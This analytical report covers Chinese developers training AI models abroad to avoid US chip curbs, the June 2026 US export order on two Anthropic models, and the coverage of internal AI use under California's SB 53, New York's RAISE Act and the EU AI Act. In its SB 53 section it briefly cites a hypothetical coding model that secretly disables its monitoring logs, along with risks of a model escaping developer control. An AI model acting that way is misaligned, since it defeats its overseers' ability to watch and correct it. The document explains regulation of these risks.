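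*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes one such training run. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers trained the model there and returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

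Most of the skilled work had taken place before they left. Engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew large changes would be difficult once the data was abroad. The company had used the same data centre since July 2024, first through a Singaporean subsidiary and then, at the data centre's request, through a new Malaysian one. After the report appeared, Malaysia's government began checking whether anyone had broken its laws, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

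Larger companies also trained models abroad. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, usually leased from non-Chinese owners. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

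That timing suggests that the chip restrictions caused much of the increase. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because Chinese companies also use data centres in the region for foreign customers. But serving foreign customers does not explain why a company would fly training data out of Beijing and carry the finished model back.

Some training had to stay in China whatever chips were available, because Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country. If a local client wants a model customised with its own records, the developer has to train it in China. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its models in China because it had bought many Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and engineers from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, were working at its headquarters to help it use Chinese ones.

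It is uncertain how much training has moved abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributes most of this to Chinese-made chips and rented foreign ones. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of the total. Smuggled chips end up in China, so only the rented ones represent work done abroad, and companies use some of those to serve customers rather than to train models.

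### The US rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it had designed the rule to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

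Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, as such servers usually do, their total would be about three times the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites that work as a single network, because the rule counts those sites together.

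The new rule applies according to where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it no longer matters whether a Chinese developer rents its chips in Malaysia or Norway, or whether it does so through a local subsidiary. The US also added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes exemptions for companies with US headquarters that file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

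A week earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), some Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centres to reserve capacity because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made tighter controls more likely. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access.

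The effects came quickly. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that the developer Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba said the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). These companies were replacing the restricted hardware because moving the work again would not have helped.

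### What the moves have in common

| Case | What the restriction applied to | What moved | What stayed | Did moving bring relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Testing on California's roads | 16 cars, and later their testing operation | Headquarters and engineers | Yes, immediately |
| BASF | Selling or planting modified crops in the EU | The unit's headquarters and about 120 jobs | Research in Ghent and Berlin | No, apart from field trials |
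| RSA | Exporting encryption from the US, or using US technology or staff to make it | New development, by new staff | American engineers and their code | Yes, for products made without them |
| Chinese AI developers | Supplying advanced chips to China | Training runs | Most staff and the preparation of data | Yes, until November 2026 |

For Uber, RSA and the Chinese developers, the restriction applied to an activity or an input in a particular place, and doing the work elsewhere helped them avoid it. BASF was an exception, because the EU's rules applied to its crops wherever it developed them. It moved because few Europeans wanted the product. A rule on what can be sold in a market could have a similar effect if it made that market not worth serving, but mainly on work that only that market needs. BASF had little use for a potato bred for European farmers once it gave up selling to them.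 Google, by contrast, could still offer Bard elsewhere while it was unavailable in the EU.

None of the companies moved all of its development. Uber moved cars and Chinese developers moved training runs, which they could easily separate from the rest of their work. These moves took between a day and a few months. BASF allowed two years to transfer its staff.

The US also limited what companies could gain by moving. It barred American engineers from working on RSA's Australian product, and it eventually tied access to chips to the location of a company's headquarters. Both measures applied regardless of where the work took place.

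These four cases were chosen because development moved, so they cannot show how often restrictions drive it away. Other companies faced the same restrictions and stayed. Several carmakers and technology companies got California's permit and tested their cars there, Netscape shipped a weaker browser, and DeepSeek trained its models in China. An estimate of the rate would also have to count companies like these, which seldom make the news for staying.

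## The June 2026 US order that barred foreign nationals, including staff, from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using two new Claude models from Anthropic. The order covered the company's own staff as well as its customers, and few rules have restricted a developer's internal use of its own models so directly. In the 1990s, US encryption rules had applied export law in the opposite direction, by keeping American engineers from working on RSA's Australian product.

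### From the release to the lifting of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

US officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside the country. Executives had less than 90 minutes to take the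 models down, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company was complying. Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day over the following weekend and into Monday, a person close to the company told Reuters, whose report ran in the Miami Herald.

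Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

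Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for joint research, and staff to work alongside government testers. The published terms mostly concern releases and misuse by outsiders, and none expressly limits what Anthropic's employees may do with a model before release.

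The order applied differently to staff and customers over the weeks. The staff columns below show what it permitted in the United States without a licence, which is not necessarily what Anthropic allowed.

| Period in 2026 | US citizens and permanent residents on the staff | Foreign staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Both models | Both models | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected organisations |
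| 12 to 26 June | Both models | Neither | Neither, because Anthropic withdrew both |
| 26 to 30 June | Both models | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 for the approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Both models | Both models | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected organisations |

For foreign employees, then, the complete bar lasted 14 days. The model they regained first was the one with fewer safeguards.

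### How the deemed export rule works

For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the deemed export rule, which treats an export as going to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The rule does not count US citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons. A French engineer in San Francisco could therefore have kept using Mythos 5 if she had a green card, but not if she was on a work visa.

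Companies can usually check published lists to see whether their technology is controlled, but Anthropic found out from an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can send such a letter without the public consultation an ordinary rule would require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letters as a fairly regular tool against particular Chinese buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

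Defence contractors, aircraft makers and chip companies have employed foreigners under the deemed export rule for decades, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how. A company writes a technology control plan, which sets out who may open which files, how it screens those people, and how it checks that the plan is working. Most employees never need the controlled material. For each one who does, the company applies for a licence and sends the government that person's résumé. Some exceptions spare nationals of partner countries this procedure, but none comparable covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

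Lawyers doubted that the rule covered Anthropic's customers. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export unless technology or source code was transferred. The department could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

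The doubt is much smaller for employees who work directly with the weights, since anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture has the whole model. The order's legal basis was therefore firmest for part of Anthropic's internal use and weakest for its sales. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, plainly covers sales but leaves internal use in doubt. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, but the department lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

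### Why Anthropic could not simply block by location

The order restricted access by both location and nationality. Anthropic could have met the location restriction by geofencing, since blocking every country except the United States is technically routine. The nationality restriction was harder to meet because it also covered foreigners inside the United States. An internet address can show that a user is probably in Boston, but not whether she is a citizen or an exchange student from Seoul.

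Customers also reach the models through other companies' software. If a US bank has connected Fable 5 to its internal help desk, the requests come from the bank's system, and Anthropic cannot tell which employee typed them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned clients to look for such hidden connections, including AI agents that call the model without human involvement. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and that it disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

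That was probably true on the evening of 12 June. It would have been less true a few months later, because by then a company could have asked its users for identity documents and required business customers to vouch for their staff. Reddie also suggests that the total shutdown may have had a political purpose, since it showed Americans the disruption the order caused. Anthropic had reason to want that, but the penalties for screening mistakes are enough to explain the shutdown.

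The shutdown hurt Anthropic far more than geofencing hurt the companies that withheld products from Europe. Apple kept Siri AI off phones and tablets in 27 countries but still offered it elsewhere, while Anthropic lost the use of its two newest products in every market, including the United States.

### Use of the models inside the company

Anthropic did not have the same problem with its employees. US employers must check that everyone they hire has the right to work, so the company already knew which employees were foreign nationals. It could have cut off their access to the two models on the first evening and let the other employees keep using them.

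Anthropic has not published an account of how it applied the order to its foreign employees. Its statements mention that the order covered them but describe only the suspension for customers and users. Just Security's article on vetting, the clearest report, says that Anthropic prevented its foreign employees from using the two models. That is very likely right, since the order expressly named them and Anthropic had announced that it was complying.

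Reports conflict about how the order affected other employees. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reported that "some" employees were affected. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserted that Anthropic had suspended its own access altogether. The order did not require this, and the post is weak evidence that it happened. In messages that reached The New York Times, employees were confused about the government's reasons ("Does anyone know what to believe?") and worried about the company's future, but they did not describe anybody's work, so the messages do not resolve the conflict.

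The damage depended on how many of the staff were foreign and how much they relied on the models. The Daily Herald wrote that the bar "could upend work inside the company", and *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many employees were foreign nationals. Anthropic does not publish the share, but the same forum post relayed outside estimates of 30% to 70%. The post also gave two informal estimates of how much Mythos had sped up Anthropic's research. Some employees put it at a factor of about four, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it at 1.55.

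Losing a speed-up of 1.55 to 4 times would cut a researcher's output by about 35% to 75%. If that happened to 30% to 70% of the researchers for the ten working days between the two letters, these guesses imply that the company lost the equivalent of roughly one to five days of research.

The real loss was probably nearer the bottom of that range or below it, because foreign staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and perhaps the version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. The order named only Mythos 5, which would explain why Outlook Business found early users of Mythos still working with it during the shutdown.

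Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting models just before their release does not slow frontier development. That is a fair objection to controls that apply only to customers, but this order also took a model away from some of the people developing its successors. A permanent version could have slowed them considerably, though two weeks was too short for outsiders to see any such effect.

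### Whether work or people moved

No research or staff appear to have moved out of the United States after the order. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, still lists the company's main offices in San Francisco, but that does not show where its research takes place. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm among the risks from government action.

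Moving abroad would have made Anthropic's position worse, because the order required a licence to send the models anywhere outside the United States, including the company's Zurich office. A Swiss researcher needed a licence to use Mythos 5 in either San Francisco or Zurich, while an American would have needed one only in Zurich. To avoid the order, Anthropic would have had to develop a new model abroad, with foreign staff and without American technology, which nobody could do in 18 days.

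Anthropic's visible response was to withdraw the models, negotiate and strengthen its safeguards. It had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, but it obeyed the order within hours. This suggests that Anthropic could not easily evade a binding order from its home government, at least at short notice.

Individual researchers could move more easily than the company could. The day after the order, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go back to China. Just Security's article on vetting made a similar argument about any policy that treats foreign staff as suspects, citing a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. Neither offered evidence that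 anyone had left because of this order. Changing employers would also have been much easier than leaving the country. The order named two models from one company, so a foreign researcher who wanted to keep working with the best models could have applied to OpenAI, in the same city.

A rule for the whole industry would remove that choice. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order in early June after companies objected. Under such a rule, laboratories could have continued with citizens, permanent residents and anyone the government licensed, so Albergotti went too far in suggesting that extending Anthropic's restrictions to other laboratories might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work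 on them. But foreign researchers who could not get a licence would have had a strong reason to work abroad, and some of the research would probably have moved with them.

That pressure would come from excluding people by nationality, which has little to do with how carefully a laboratory works. An American engineer at Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 throughout June without running any extra safety tests, while a Canadian colleague could not use it at all. Anthropic could comply by switching off access. A duty to test and monitor models that staff use every day would require years of continuing work, so Anthropic's quick compliance in June 2026 is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to such a duty.

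## Laws that already cover internal use, and whether companies left

The order of June 2026 lasted 18 days and applied to one company. California has had a permanent law covering internal use since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act may also cover internal use, but lawyers have not settled to what extent. OpenAI warned that it might leave Europe while legislators were drafting the AI Act, and that engineers might leave California while legislators there were drafting an earlier bill.

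### Threats to leave the EU and California

In May 2023, OpenAI feared that the draft AI Act would treat its general-purpose models as high-risk systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in the EU. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave".

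Altman was threatening to withdraw a service, and OpenAI had no laboratory in the EU to move. It later chose Dublin for its European headquarters and in 2025 signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act. The final Act gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties, closer to what OpenAI had asked for. The threat may have helped, but the French and German governments also pressed for lighter rules.

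According to the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and would have required their developers to set up safety governance before training began. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would also have barred its developer from using it, even internally, for anything except training and evaluating it.

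In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Wiener replied that this "makes no sense", because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. He added that technology companies had predicted the same exodus over California's privacy law, and that it never happened.

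Wiener's reply works well for established companies, which would still have had to comply as long as they sold to Californians. It is weaker for entrepreneurs, who might start their next company in another state because they expect more laws, although few start-ups would have reached the $100 million threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody found out who was right. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

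### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

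The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

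A large frontier developer has these duties concerning internal use:

- It must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, and it must follow that framework.
- The framework must cover how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.
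- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

An incident can happen entirely inside the company. For example, a model that writes code for engineers might secretly disable the logging meant to monitor it. The company must report this if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

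SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or the federal government, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report internally.

The law does not require a developer to ask permission before using a model, to pass a particular test, or to stop using a model that does badly. The public learns little about internal use, because a developer has to publish a report on a specific model only when it makes that model available to outsiders, and the quarterly summaries are confidential.

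Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law does not define "extensively" and that the state receives summaries without the underlying test results. No independent party checks the summaries. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to matter. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February, and have a very different system by March without having to update the state before the next summary.

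According to an evaluation by the research group METR, cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, companies' internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Because three months is longer than that lead, a summary could also reach the state after the model it describes has gone on sale.

Compliance probably costs a large developer little. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made that practice compulsory and added the summaries, incident reports and staff protections. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

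Whether SB 53 covers a company depends on computing power and revenue. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing power falls outside the law, which is one reason the state must review the definitions every year from 2027.

The definitions do not mention where a developer is based or where it trains its models, but California still needs some connection to the company. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, including farms in other states. By the same reasoning, if a developer moved to Texas but kept selling a model to Californians, those sales would probably be enough of a connection for it to still have duties for that model. It is less certain that California could demand a summary about another model that the company used only in Texas.

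### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The rewritten act dropped that ban and copied most of SB 53, including its definitions and its duties on internal use.

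The remaining differences are in the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
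| Registration | None | A filing every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The filing lists the company's main owners, its offices in New York and three people the state can contact. A developer that operates in New York without filing can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Kwon and Casper consider registration an advantage of New York's law over California's, because the regulator learns which companies to watch, though not which models those companies use internally.

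The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, offers or runs it at least partly in New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises any company that does business in New York and develops such models to check whether the act covers it.

The test applies to each model separately. Suppose a Californian company sells one model in New York and uses a stronger, unreleased model only in San Francisco. The act covers the first model but not the second. It would probably cover the second as soon as an employee in the company's Manhattan office began using it.

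The company could avoid that by blocking the Manhattan office's access to the stronger model, and a New York laboratory could avoid it by moving its work to New Jersey. Neither step would help much, because SB 53 already imposes nearly the same duties on large developers in California.

### Federal bills and the attempt to override state laws

No federal law on internal use appears to have passed by early December 2026. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. Kwon and Casper found that it would be hard to enforce against a company that used its model only internally. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, which would have little effect on a developer that didn't plan to release one. The department would also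 have to know that an unreleased model existed before it could request these materials.

The federal government has put more effort into overriding state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing such laws anyway.

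An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that Congress do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). This ban would probably cover SB 53, which by its own terms yields to federal law. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

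A Senate draft from September combined an override of state laws with stricter federal rules. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The argument over state laws was still going on at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC contended that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

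### The EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act affects some internal use through its ordinary rules on products. Once a developer's most capable models come under the Act because it sells them in the Union, its duties cover their development as well as their release. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets out what this involves. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo, identifies the commitments that matter most for internal use:

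- Signatories assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release.
- They continue to develop or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.
- They report how they have used it, including to develop or check other models.
- They treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of serious risk.

The second commitment goes further than SB 53 because it could require a developer to stop using its own model. But the developer makes the judgement and, as Kwon and Casper point out, also sets the criteria for what is acceptable. Developers must report serious incidents to the regulator even if they happen before release.

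The Act's fines are much larger than California's. For providers of general-purpose models, they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

These duties apply when a company places a model on the Union market, so moving a laboratory would not end them. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, arguing that it went beyond the Act, but still placed Muse Spark on the Union market the following April. Meta evidently saw no need to do more than refuse to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

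### Whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside the company

The Act distinguishes between a model and a system, and this distinction partly determines how the Act treats a model that a developer uses internally but has not placed on the market. A model is roughly the trained weights, while a system adds the software, tools and permissions that let the model do things such as read a company's code and run experiments.

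There is a good argument that the Act applies to AI systems used internally. Article 2 covers providers that put a system into service in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that this naturally describes a developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal coding assistant. Article 2 also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems. Its provision on output used in the Union could apply if a company ran a research system in California and its Paris staff used the results.

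General-purpose models are more difficult because Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. A developer can argue that the legislators left out internal use on purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo's main answer relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model is of little use on its own, so nearly every model that does serious work inside a company is part of such a system. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover narrow internal tools but exempt the most powerful models.

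But recital 97 also contains the best argument against Pistillo. It exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote. An AI company could argue that its internal model is not essential because its chatbot would work just as well if humans had written the training code. A regulator could reply that a company whose models write most of its code could not release its next product without them.

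Pistillo also notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. This supports his case, but the guidelines are not binding and presumably still allow the exception in recital 97. The recital is not binding either. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of a different recital, on research, because a recital cannot override the Act's articles. A developer could make the same objection to his use of recital 97.

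#### The two exclusions for research

Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, two exclusions might still exempt AI research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly. A general-purpose model that also drafts emails for the legal department is not used solely for research, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product.

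He draws that line by borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception would be scientific research, as would taking a model apart to see how it works. Finding a way to use computer chips more efficiently in training would be product research.

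The analogy has weaknesses, some of which Pistillo raises himself. Scientific research can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, so scale is a poor test of it. Purpose can also be unclear, because a team may study a new learning method out of curiosity and the company may then build its next model on it. The GDPR is closer in subject to the AI Act than chemicals law is, and its broad view of scientific research includes privately funded work and technological development.

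Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion covers work on a model, such as training and testing, and ends when staff start using the model for their jobs. On that reading, a company can train a model without coming under the Act, but comes under it by using that model to build the next one. The company could reply that building the next model is itself development work on a product not yet on the market, and the text does not clearly rule that out.

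Kwon and Casper largely agree with Pistillo. They think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not count as scientific research, and that recital 97 would bring most internal models under the law. Their agreement is not independent support, because they cite an earlier version of his work and thank him for his comments. They add that if a model stays internal, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, because developers have to submit the detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

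Pistillo calls the question open, and neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled it since. His reading fits the phrase "for own use" better, but developers of general-purpose models have a serious defence in the recital 97 exception.

If his reading prevailed, where a developer's researchers work would start to matter. Each way he says the Act could apply requires a link to the Union: the system, its users or its output must be there, or the model must be on the Union market. If a Californian developer did not sell a model in Europe, it could avoid the Act for that model by keeping the model and its output away from its Paris office. Apple and Google had no such reason to reduce their European research when they withheld products. This developer might have one, and hiring its next researcher in London would be easier than cutting off its Paris researchers from its best model.

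### What developers did after SB 53 took effect

The large developers in California responded to SB 53 mainly by publishing documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and others published or updated theirs. Some companies now write about their internal use of models. Pistillo cites Meta's 2026 safety framework, which defines internal deployment, and Anthropic's reports, which describe using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them. The law may not be the reason for these disclosures, since OpenAI had already disclosed in 2023 that it used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release.

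The quarterly summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether every developer has sent them or how much they contain. The state will publish its first overview of reported incidents in 2027, without naming companies.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misbehavior by a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, disputes like this give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

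No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued California in December 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

Companies put more effort into lobbying than into relocating. Before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked him to treat developers as compliant if they followed the EU's Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group called Leading the Future, which favours one federal standard over state laws. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. A federal law that overrode state laws would free every developer from SB 53, and supporting a campaign for one costs far less than moving a laboratory.

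No developer appears to have moved research out of California because of SB 53. OpenAI announced a large expansion in London a month after the law took effect, but it had opened that office in 2023. Doing research in London also would not obviously exempt a developer from the law, which applies based on the developer's size and computing power.

It would be surprising if any company had left because of SB 53. A developer can meet its duties on internal use with a published document, four summaries a year and a procedure for reporting incidents, and the largest penalty for a violation is less than many laboratories pay a single senior researcher. Even a company that would relocate to avoid a strict limit on using its best model would have stayed under this law. The law has also been in force for less than a year, and Kwon and Casper's criticisms suggest that a developer that disliked a duty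 could often satisfy it with a brief summary or a narrow definition of "extensively".

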